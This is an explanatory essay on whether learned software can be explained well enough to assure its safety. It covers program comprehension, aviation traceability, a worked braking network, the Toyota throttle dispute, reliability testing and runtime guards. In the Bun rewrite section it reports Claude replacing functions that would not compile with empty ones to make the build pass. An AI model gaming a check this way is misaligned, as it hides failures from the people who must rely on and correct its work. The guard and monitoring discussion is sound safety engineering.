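# Can machine-learned software be explained to experienced engineers well enough to assure its safety?

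## How engineers understand software, and what changes when it is learned

Learned software gets its behaviour from training on data. Its developers collect examples, choose a general mathematical form and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in that form until the outputs fit the examples. Conventional software consists of steps written as code by people, or by tools following a readable design. Both kinds now run in cars and hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone. Before either is used there, somebody has to carry out safety assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With conventional software, experienced engineers do much of this work by reading the program, tracing what it does and questioning it. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether anything comparable is possible with learned software.

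The disagreement depends on what counts as an explanation. For an engineer, an explanation is an account of why software behaves as it does, good enough to let her predict, check or change the software. This is a demanding standard, because someone with such an explanation should be able to say in advance what the program will do with an input nobody has tried.

### Reading an unfamiliar program

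Researchers call the work of understanding software "program comprehension." In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson cite a field study that found programmers spend 58% of their working time on it, with senior developers spending less than juniors.

That effort produces a mental model, an internal picture of a program's parts, how they connect and how the whole behaves, good enough for the programmer to run the program in her head. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies from 1977 to 2020 and found a good deal of agreement on how programmers build one. A programmer guesses what a piece of code does from a name, a comment or a familiar pattern, then looks for evidence that confirms or refutes the guess.

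Suppose an engineer inherits the software of a car's emergency brake. In a module called `gap_monitor`, she finds a function called `should_brake`, which she expects to compare a distance with a threshold that depends on speed. She checks the design document, which may be out of date, and reads the function. Then she runs the program with a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, using a debugger to pause it and display the values it holds. She keeps her mental model of the function if the answer matches her prediction, and otherwise she has learned where that model is wrong.

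In *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?*, Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 professionals at seven companies work to understand software for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. Of the 21 who could run their software, 16 used a debugger. Nine voiced questions or hypotheses while they worked. For 21 of the 28, the main source of information was source code and its comments; for four, it was documents. Seventeen rated talking to colleagues above written documentation. Ten complained about cryptic names, and one said a function name had misled him. The seven developers at an automotive company could not run their programs because the complete system needed special hardware. They relied on naming conventions instead, and had built their own translator to turn coded names into readable ones.

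*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) restates the usual finding that experts work down from a hypothesis to the details, while novices build up from single statements. Heinonen and colleagues cite some studies that contradict this, and much of the older research used laboratory exercises in languages such as BASIC and Fortran, so the difference is probably less clear than textbooks suggest. Experts also perform worse when code does not appear in the order they expect, a result that is more relevant to learned software. Part of their skill is recognising patterns that other programmers also use, which helps less where those patterns are missing.

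Engineers do not understand a large system the way they understand a single function. Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced practitioners, surveyed 56, and sorted their answers into levels of understanding. Black-box understanding means knowing what goes into a component and what comes out. White-box understanding means knowing how the component turns one into the other. Beyond both is what they call "unboxable" understanding, which means knowing the intentions and assumptions behind the code. Engineers cannot reconstruct these from the code itself and have to get them from a document or the original author. The interviewees avoided the deeper levels whenever they could. They treated most components as black boxes and looked inside one only when a bug or a change forced them to. This is a reasonable way to work because they can look inside when they need to.

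It used to be fairly safe to assume that a person who had changed a program correctly had understood it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Faster but Not Wiser*. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first unaided and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on a comprehension test showed no corresponding improvement (p = 0.59). The study is small, and every student did the unaided task first, so practice may have affected the comparison. The result is still a useful warning for assurance, where people are tempted to treat a passing test as a sign that somebody knows why it passed. The students also had source code they could read, unlike engineers trying to understand what a model has learned.

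### From requirement to line of code

Safety engineering formalises the same habits. The best-known example is DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft. Its first version dates from 1982, and regulators recognised the current one in 2013. The standard grades software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, for which it sets no objectives.

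In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructed the reasoning that the standard leaves implicit. In their reconstruction, the argument for Level D has two parts. The first is that the software's high-level requirements correctly refine the requirements of the larger system. The second is that the program, in the form that the computer runs, satisfies those high-level requirements. For more critical software, the argument adds intermediate steps, including low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.

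Traceability connects the steps. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, designers must be able to trace from a requirement down to each line of code and back up again, including the test cases. At Level D they need to trace only to the high-level requirements, but at Levels A to C they must trace all the way to source code. NASA explains in its software handbook that both directions matter because engineers tracing down can find parts of the design that nobody coded, and engineers tracing up can find code that no part of the design called for.

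In the emergency brake, an engineer can identify each link in the chain. It might start with a requirement that the car stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The low-level requirement is then to command braking when the gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second. One line of code makes that comparison, and a test checks that the brakes come on at a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres.

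All of this becomes evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Holloway and Graydon divide such an argument into a conclusion, the premises that support it, the context and assumptions on which it depends, and a "warrant", the reason why those premises justify that conclusion. Test results, hazard logs and mathematical theorems can all serve as evidence. The warrant is harder to supply, even for the aviation standard. For many of its objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why meeting them should be enough, and could only write down that it was. Their reconstruction also assumes that a separate process has identified the hazards and set the system requirements properly. If a requirement specifies two seconds and that is too short on ice, a car whose code traces perfectly to the requirement can still hit a lorry.

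So the traditional standard of comparison also has gaps, which engineers fill with judgement, but at every stage they have something readable to base that judgement on.

### What training replaces

The most common kind of learned software is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input to the network.

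Training sets the network's weights, which usually start at random values. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the example's answer. For each weight, it then works out whether a small increase would increase or reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds, the network gives good answers on its examples and, if the developers did their work well, on new inputs too.

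McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compare the machine-learning life cycle with the conventional one. A conventional team goes from requirements through design to code, then tests larger and larger assemblies, refining the safety requirements at every stage. A machine-learning team gathers data representative of the problem, trains a model, and measures it against criteria such as the number of false alarms in a search for tumours. The team repeats this process until the results are good enough.

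When software is learned, both ends of the old chain remain, but the middle is gone. Anyone can write the requirement "recognise pedestrians", and testers can count how many pedestrians the system misses. But nobody knows how to write the low-level requirement that specifies which patterns of light amount to a pedestrian, which is why the developers turned to examples in the first place. The examples serve as the specification, but an engineer cannot match parts of it to particular weights, because any example may have changed any weight slightly. The backward trace that NASA recommends for catching code with no source in the design is useless here because no weight has such a source.

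People still make decisions when software is learned, and they can account for them. They choose the data, and can show whether it includes every kind of road junction in the country where the car will drive. They also decide how many false alarms to accept, such as those from life-size pictures of people on the side of a bus, in exchange for missing fewer pedestrians. McDermid and colleagues insist that an explanation of the model must come with an account of these choices. They are right about responsibility, but a full record of how a team selected its images would still not let an engineer predict what the trained network will do with the next one. Because no one wrote the network's weights, she also cannot ask anyone what a particular weight is for.

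### One rule, written twice

A very small network shows which part of the difficulty comes from neural networks as such and which part comes from training, size and raw inputs. Take the braking rule again, with g for the gap in metres and v for the speed in metres per second. The conventional version is one line: brake if g is less than 2v. A network with two neurons in its middle layer can do the same job:

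h1 = ReLU(2v − g)

h2 = ReLU(g − 2v)

output = h1 − h2, and the car brakes if the output is positive.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Two cases with the same gap and different speeds come out like this:

| v | g | 2v − g | h1 | h2 | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | brake |
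| 10 | 30 | −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | do not brake |

The network agrees with the written rule on every input, not just in the two cases, and an engineer can prove this in one line. For any number x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the output equals 2v − g, which is positive exactly when g is less than 2v. Software is therefore not unreadable just because it is a neural network.

Those weights are tidy because a person chose them. Suppose that training had produced these instead:

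h1 = ReLU(0.74v − 0.36g − 0.21)

h2 = ReLU(−2.62v + 1.33g + 0.48)

output = 2.70 h1 − 0.76 h2

This network makes the same decisions as the written rule in both cases in the table. At 20 metres per second, though, the written rule brakes at any gap below 40 metres, and the trained network only below about 39.77. With a gap of 39.9 metres, h1 is 0.226, h2 is 1.147 and the output is roughly −0.26, so the car does not brake when the written rule would have braked. The engineer has to decide whether that 23-centimetre difference is a defect, a quirk of the examples or an improvement. In the written version, she would look at the 2 and then look up the requirement behind it. In the network, no single number corresponds to the 2, because all eight numbers together determine when the car brakes. The eight values are not unique either, since doubling every number inside the brackets of h1 and halving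 the 2.70 leaves the network's output unchanged. She can still recover the approximate rule with a little algebra, but only because there are so few numbers.

That option isn't available for large networks. Every ReLU unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off gives the network a different formula. Two units allow four patterns, and twenty units, given enough inputs, allow 1,048,576. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, a software engineer's account of language models (the systems behind chatbots), Goedecke describes a toy model that passes 100 numbers through a series of steps, each with a 100 by 100 grid of weights. Each step has 10,000 weights, and he adds that real models are a couple of orders of magnitude larger. He points out that one can list all the interactions without explaining anything.

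A network that works from camera images isn't given v and g. A camera with a million pixels and three colours produces three million numbers, none of which is the gap. If the car ahead moves half a lane to the left, or the sun goes behind a cloud, many of those numbers change while the gap stays the same. The network may compute something like a distance in its middle layers, but it may also rely on something that merely accompanied short distances in the training images, such as a dark patch of road under a bumper. The weights look much the same either way. McDermid and colleagues note more generally that a model's structure may not match the features people would use, and they mention image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see.

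The engineer can still run the network, stop it at any point and read every activation exactly, which is more than the seven automotive developers in the study by Roehm and colleagues could do with their C code. But she has no name, module boundary or line of the design to compare those values with, so she cannot form a hypothesis in her usual way.

### One decision or the whole system

Specialists distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the whole system. People often confuse the two. For the braking rule, a local explanation is "The car braked because the gap was 30 metres and it needed 40", and a global one is "The car brakes whenever it is less than two seconds behind". It is easy to get from either to the other for a written rule, but for a large network, a correct explanation of one decision may not help at all in predicting the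 next.

Different people need different kinds of explanation. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, assigns global explanations mainly to developers, who have to predict and correct a model's errors, and local ones to end users, who want to understand an individual decision. McDermid and colleagues add regulators, who need a global picture before they approve a system, and accident investigators, who need both kinds. They doubt that a running commentary would help the person in a self-driving car. They also note that for complex models local methods are far more common than global ones. This is awkward for safety assurance, because engineers mainly need global explanations.

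Explanations can nonetheless reveal things that testing misses. McDermid and colleagues describe two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was nearly identical, at 86.5% and 87.1%, so a hospital could have chosen either based on the test figures alone. The researchers then applied a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The first network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age and relied on signs that a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender. The researchers add that a near-zero score for ethnicity does not show that a model is free of bias.

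That caution suggests judging any explanation by two properties, faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the software computes. "It brakes when it is less than two seconds behind" is a fairly faithful account of the trained braking network, but at 20 metres per second it is false for gaps between 39.77 and 40 metres. Coverage is the share of a system's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. An exact description of what the network does above 15 metres per second would be perfectly faithful but would leave all slower driving unexplained. The methods in use, as McDermid and colleagues put it, are often approximations and give partial and selective information, and presenting them as more complete than they are encourages unwarranted trust. To use an explanation as evidence in a safety case, an engineer therefore has to know how faithful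 it is and how much it covers, and both are hard to measure for a network with millions of weights.

There are roughly five views on what to do about this. Some people reply that engineers understand conventional software poorly too, so the comparison makes the old methods look better than they are. Others accept that learned components are opaque and want a simpler, separately assured component to check or override each one. A third group would use only models simple enough to read wherever the stakes are high. Many researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside learned software, hope to read trained networks much as engineers read programs. Finally, some think partial explanations are enough, provided each answers a question stated in advance.

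## The view that conventional software is poorly understood too

People who think conventional and learned software differ only in degree can point to how engineers work. Engineers treat most components as black boxes, and often the person who wrote the part they need has left. The resulting software still flies aircraft and runs power stations. If safety assurance has always coped with software that nobody fully understands, then learned software is only a more extreme case of a familiar problem, and it would be unfair to hold it to a standard that conventional software doesn't meet.

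### The software understanding gap

Four US government bodies made this complaint officially in January 2025, in *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (CISA, 2025). They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the military research agency DARPA, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the National Security Agency. By "software understanding" they mean building and assessing systems to verify that they work, and are safe and secure, in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The gap arises because manufacturers build software that greatly outstrips their ability to understand it. The agencies blame decades of investment in producing software without a similar investment in understanding it, and they think the gap is widening faster and faster.

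The agencies' evidence is mostly a list of failures. In 2007, twelve F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when an onboard computer crashed at the International Date Line, disabling navigation, fuel and communication systems. A software fault cut off emergency services for 11 million people. Pentagon testers routinely found critical security flaws in weapons under development, and had probably found only a fraction of them. The agencies also cite an estimate that defective software cost the US economy more than $2 trillion in 2022.

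Some of this evidence is weaker than the agencies suggest. The date-line crash is a good example of behaviour that nobody had foreseen. But the $2 trillion includes the cost of replacing old systems and abandoning failed projects, which can happen with software that people understand well. The agencies never measure understanding, so their claim that the gap is accelerating rests on their own judgement, and they were making a case for more funding.

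They want the owners of important systems to be able to ask questions about any program and get rigorous answers quickly, before it goes into service. To make this possible, they propose new procurement rules, fewer legal obstacles to examining suppliers' code, shared standards for analysis tools and sustained research funding, which they measure against the $11 billion that Congress gave to computer hardware research. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) describes a workshop where most of the specialists thought that software understanding could improve 10- to 100-fold or more, and that many of the obstacles were not technical. NASA accepted in *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) that the problem directly affects its missions and software assurance.

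### Toyota's throttle

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota used sensors, a motor and software instead of a mechanical link to connect the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Such reports were rare, about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles, and increased with publicity. The US car safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

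For NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), engineers spent four months studying the 2005 Camry's software, which had more than 280,000 lines. They used several tools to scan the code for common defects, built mathematical models of the throttle functions and checked the models against real cars. They had more help than most engineers who inherit a program. NASA reports that they had four scheduled meetings a day with Toyota's engineers and made more than 100 formal requests for information, and that staff in Japan worked on some of these requests overnight.

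The team identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle without leaving a fault code. One required two precisely matched electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system missed, and the team found no path in the code that could start such a malfunction. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and that the cars could not record what the software was doing before an incident. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out those reservations when he said in a U.S. Department of Transportation release, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

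Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines, disagreed. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) stated that lawyers suing Toyota had hired him. He and three colleagues had access to the code for about 18 months. In October 2013 he testified in Oklahoma about the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that killed Barbara Schwarz and injured the driver, Jean Bookout.

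*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a set of slides by Barr (2013), reports more than 11,000 global variables. A global variable is a stored value that any part of a program can read or change, so an engineer who finds a wrong value in one has to suspect the whole program. Philip Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs, testified that five or ten would have been fine. Barr also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which equals one plus the number of decisions. The braking function, with its single comparison, scores 2. In the Camry, 67 functions scored above 50, which Barr called "untestable". The function that computed the throttle angle scored over 100, which he called "unmaintainable", meaning that fixing one bug in it would probably create another. These labels are a little too strong, because the score ignores how hard each branch is to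 follow. For example, a function that picks one of 60 warning messages also scores above 50 but is easy to read.

According to Barr, a single flipped bit in memory could make the car accelerate out of control. The main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, which took turns. One of them, known at the trial as Task X, controlled the throttle and contained most of the failsafes. If a flipped bit stopped Task X, the throttle could stick or move to a corrupted value, and the failsafes that should have reacted would not be running. In a vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90 after this task stopped, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds.

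The two teams had also worked from different information. NASA believed that the memory had circuits to detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had none. Toyota had told NASA that the program used less than half of its stack, the memory that holds data for functions that are still running, but Barr calculated 94% in the worst case. NASA never received the code for a separate monitoring chip, and Toyota had no copy.

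According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, the jury found "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. That August, Toyota had asked another court to strike Barr's report, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers were using it to bring in a new theory of the defect, according to a news article that Benjaminson (2014) reposted. Barr could not say with certainty which defect had caused the Oklahoma crash. He thought the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, and argued that restarting the car erased the evidence. Koopman (2014) summed up NASA's work as having neither found a "smoking gun" nor exonerated the system.

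Two teams of specialists spent a combined 22 months studying a program written by people, and nobody can say for sure what it did on that day in 2007. This is good evidence that having the source code does not guarantee an explanation. It is weaker evidence that engineers could not understand the code, because NASA had little time and was wrong about the hardware, and the other team, which had more time and better information, found much more.

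### Thinking one understands

Readable code can also make engineers overconfident. The "illusion of explanatory depth" is the tendency to believe that one understands a complex system in detail until somebody asks for a step-by-step explanation. For example, an engineer may feel sure that she knows how the emergency brake works but be unable to tell a colleague what `gap_monitor` returns if mud covers the sensor. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) applies this idea, which comes from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, to people who review safety evidence. Bloomfield worries that reviewers mistake a familiar or fluent document for their own grasp of the system, and he wants safety cases to include explicit evidence of what people understand.

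"Epistemic debt" is the widening gap between how complex a system is and how well its developers understand it. The name is modelled on technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers knowingly take to deliver sooner. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) points out that technical debt is in the code, where others can find it, whereas epistemic debt is in the developer's head and easily goes unnoticed.

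Sankaranarayanan studied 78 novice programmers as they built a web application. One group worked by hand, another used an AI assistant freely, and a third had to explain each block of generated code before adding it. A second language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. To pass, a participant needed at least a 3, which meant explaining why the code worked as well as what it did. The two AI groups did about equally well at building the application, and better than the group without AI. Participants then had 30 minutes to maintain the application without the assistant. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code.

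Results from novices may not apply to experienced engineers, but Sankaranarayanan also cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which professional developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help did 17% worse on understanding, reading and debugging code. The lower failure rate in the group that had to explain its code is more encouraging for assurance, because it suggests that people can gain much of the understanding they lack if they are required to. They could do this because they had the generated code to explain.

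### When AI writes the code

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude model rewrote Bun in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, describes how he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents several kinds of memory error.

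At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added over a million. Reading them at one line per second would take about 278 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner monitored the output, and when he found a problem he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two other copies of Claude, shown only the new code and told to find faults in it, reviewed every line. They caught, for example, code that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner also relied on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. He needed these precautions because when he told Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was probably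 already running on millions of devices.

Figures on how much generated code people read are scarce, and one project run by the program's own creator can't show what people do in general. Bun was also a favourable case because people had already worked out the design in Zig. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical translation of the old code, so that his team could still maintain it, and left the tidying up for later. If an AI writes a program from a paragraph of instructions, there is no earlier version to consult.

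AI may also help people trust code they have not read. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Suppose the emergency brake stores speed in quarters of a metre per second and keeps the doubled value in eight bits, which can hold whole numbers up to 255. At 20 metres per second, the stored speed is 80, doubling gives 160, and the test with a 30-metre gap passes. At 33 metres per second, the stored speed is 132 and doubling gives 264, which does not fit, so the value wraps round to 8. The car now brakes only when the gap is under 2 metres, instead of 66. The original test misses this error, but any attempt to prove the function correct at every speed will fail.

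Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most projects. Language models can now write proofs, and engineers do not have to trust the model, because a separate, much simpler program checks each step. The CISA report lists both formal methods and AI among the foundations for closing the gap. DARPA alone has started 10 programmes on provable methods in 12 years, and large technology companies have found that rigorous analysis is cost-effective for selected problems.

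A proof is only as good as its specification. Bloomfield points out that people who rely on proved software still have to know whether the model behind the proof applies, and what doubts remain about the tools. But a specification can be far shorter than the program, so a person may be able to read all of it even when she could never read all the code. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a network that recognises pedestrians, though.

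### What engineers can recover

Engineers don't understand all the conventional software they certify, so critics of learned software would do better to argue that engineers know how to improve bad code. They can refactor it, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Toyota's engineers could have split the throttle function into smaller ones, restricted which parts of the program could change each variable, and rerun the same tests after every step. Barr also proposed a one-line safeguard for the monitoring chip, which would reset the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He said the chip already received the signals it needed and had room for the extra instructions.

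Engineers can also compare code with what its programmers intended. Toyota's programmers kept backup copies of many critical variables to guard against corruption, but Barr found that they kept none for the target throttle angle. He could call this a defect because he could see from the rest of the code what they had been trying to do. NASA's engineers could also ask the people responsible for the throttle what a function was for, which is impossible with a network's weights. Developers can retrain a network that makes mistakes, but retraining may change many weights at once, so they have to recheck that everything else still works.

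Supporters of the "degree" view can reply that the intentions behind old code are sometimes lost when its programmers leave, and that code an AI wrote from a vague request may never have had a clear purpose. The names and comments in such AI-written code may be only a model's guess at what somebody wanted. This does blur the line between conventional and machine-learned software. But an engineer can still take one function, decide what it should do, test it against that decision and replace it if it fails.

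Size, mess, false confidence and a shortage of readers are problems for both kinds of software, and differ only in degree. But engineers know how to make conventional software easier to understand if someone pays for the work, whereas nobody can promise that more work on a trained network will uncover a design they could read. Tools that were a hundred times better at tracing code might well have settled the Toyota case, but tracing a network's multiplications faster would not explain them.

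## The view that learned components must be guarded because they cannot be understood

Even if nobody can promise that a trained network contains a readable design, engineers can still try to build systems whose safety does not depend on reading one. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability perspective" in their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. Both have backgrounds in engineering critical systems such as flight controls.

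Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people should rely on a critical component only if they understand almost completely what it does, how, why and in what surroundings. Nobody understands learned components this well, so they want engineers to trust them as little as possible and base the safety case on other parts of the system. They acknowledge that researchers have linked some concepts to groups of neurons, but consider this well short of what assurance needs. They contrast their position with a "trustworthiness perspective", whose supporters try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Their report treats the two as ends of a spectrum and finds merit in both. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) more bluntly told developers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI,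 treating learned parts as untrusted black boxes.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing the environment to assembling the safety case. Learned software causes most trouble at two of them: specifying how the system will work, and verifying that the finished product meets its safety requirements. Verification is the step aviation does best. According to the paper, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed, even though engineers mostly use code reviews, automated code analysis and tests. The crashes came from bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software apparently did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it. A team that adopts a learned component therefore gives up the most reliable step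 in the process and is still exposed to errors in the requirements.

### Testing for very rare failures

Testers could try to make up for the missing understanding by running the network for a very long time, with the length depending on how rare failures must be. For airliners, regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the combined life of all aircraft of one type, which can total a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. A critical system may therefore fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

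Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate she cannot rule out is the one for which

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 aircraft flying without pause, the test would take 34 years, and it would have to start again if anybody changed the software.

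Other ways of setting up the problem give similarly hopeless answers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure. She should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby use this even-chance standard, so they give a figure of about 115,000 years for aircraft instead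 of 342,000.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

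Simulation can supply many more hours of testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the uncertainty then lies in the test equipment and in whatever decides whether an answer was right. For a network that recognises pedestrians, testers would also have to show that the simulated streets resemble real ones in every way that affects the network, and they don't know which ways those are.

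The required testing is more feasible for cars. In the United States, slightly more than 10 people die for every billion miles driven. To show a rate below one death per billion miles, a company would need 3 billion miles without a death. At 30 miles per hour, 10,000 cars could cover that in about 14 months of nonstop driving. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would settle for a tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's road deaths. To show that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, the company would need to run the same fleet for more than 11 years. Each time it retrained the network, it would also have to argue that the old miles still counted.

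### What prior confidence is worth

Regulators certify aircraft software without 342,000 years of testing, and its safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to what engineers know before testing begins. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines prior confidence in a design with a run of successful tests.

Suppose engineers have examined a system and are 90% sure that it contains no dangerous fault. They run it for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to know its chances of surviving the next 10,000. It will survive if it has no fault, but otherwise its chances depend on how often the fault causes a failure, which nobody knows. On his SRI web page, Rushby credits Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo with showing that there is a worst case, which engineers can assume to be sure their estimate is not too optimistic.

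A frequent fault would probably have appeared during the test, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for the next 10,000 hours too. The worst fault lies in between. In this example, it has a 78% chance of staying hidden for 1,000 hours, and therefore only an 8% chance (0.78 multiplied by itself ten times) of staying hidden for 10,000. Before the test, the engineers gave a 10% chance that the system had a fault. After the clean run, this becomes

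(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.78) ≈ 0.08.

The chance of a failure in the next 10,000 hours is then about 0.08 × 0.92, or 7%. So the system has at least a 93% chance of surviving a period ten times as long as the test, compared with 9% for the observer who knew nothing about the design. If the engineers had been only 10% sure at the start that the system was free of faults, they could have claimed no more than about 16%.

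A manufacturer can then build up confidence in stages. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, perhaps 100,000 hours in total, and 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that much flying. The first year's flying then justifies a larger fleet in the second, and so on. Koopman, who testified for the plaintiffs in the Toyota case, objects that early users carry more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but reply that the risk is acceptable at every stage.

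The 90% is an expert judgement, supported mainly by aviation's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so eight successes would justify 90%. But "success" here means that the product met its extreme target, which may take decades of service to establish. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence of how much good practice improves the odds of success.

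Engineers have much less to base such a judgement on for a learned component, because it has no readable design to examine. The method also needs a fair chance that the component has no dangerous fault at all, but everyone expects a pedestrian detector to miss somebody eventually. It is more useful to estimate how often that will happen, which again requires the long tests.

### A simple component that checks a learned one

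A guard is a simpler, separately assured component that checks a learned one while it runs and overrides it if necessary. To verify a network in advance, engineers would have to show that it behaves safely in every possible situation, whereas a guard only has to check the situations that arise.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example, a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position and speed, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Suppose the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, so the guidance system takes control 50 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and measurement error. Engineers can trace that rule to a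 requirement and check every line of it without knowing anything about the network. If the network flies badly, the guidance system will have to take over repeatedly, but the drone will stay inside the geofence.

A guard that keeps intervening makes a system useless, so engineers often add a layer that acts before the guard has to. Nuclear power stations usually have three layers. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The safety case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby would build a self-driving car the same way, with a learned driver, a more cautious learned system, and a simple conventional backup. Engineers can then accept modest evidence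 for the cautious system, because they claim only that it keeps the backup's interventions rare.

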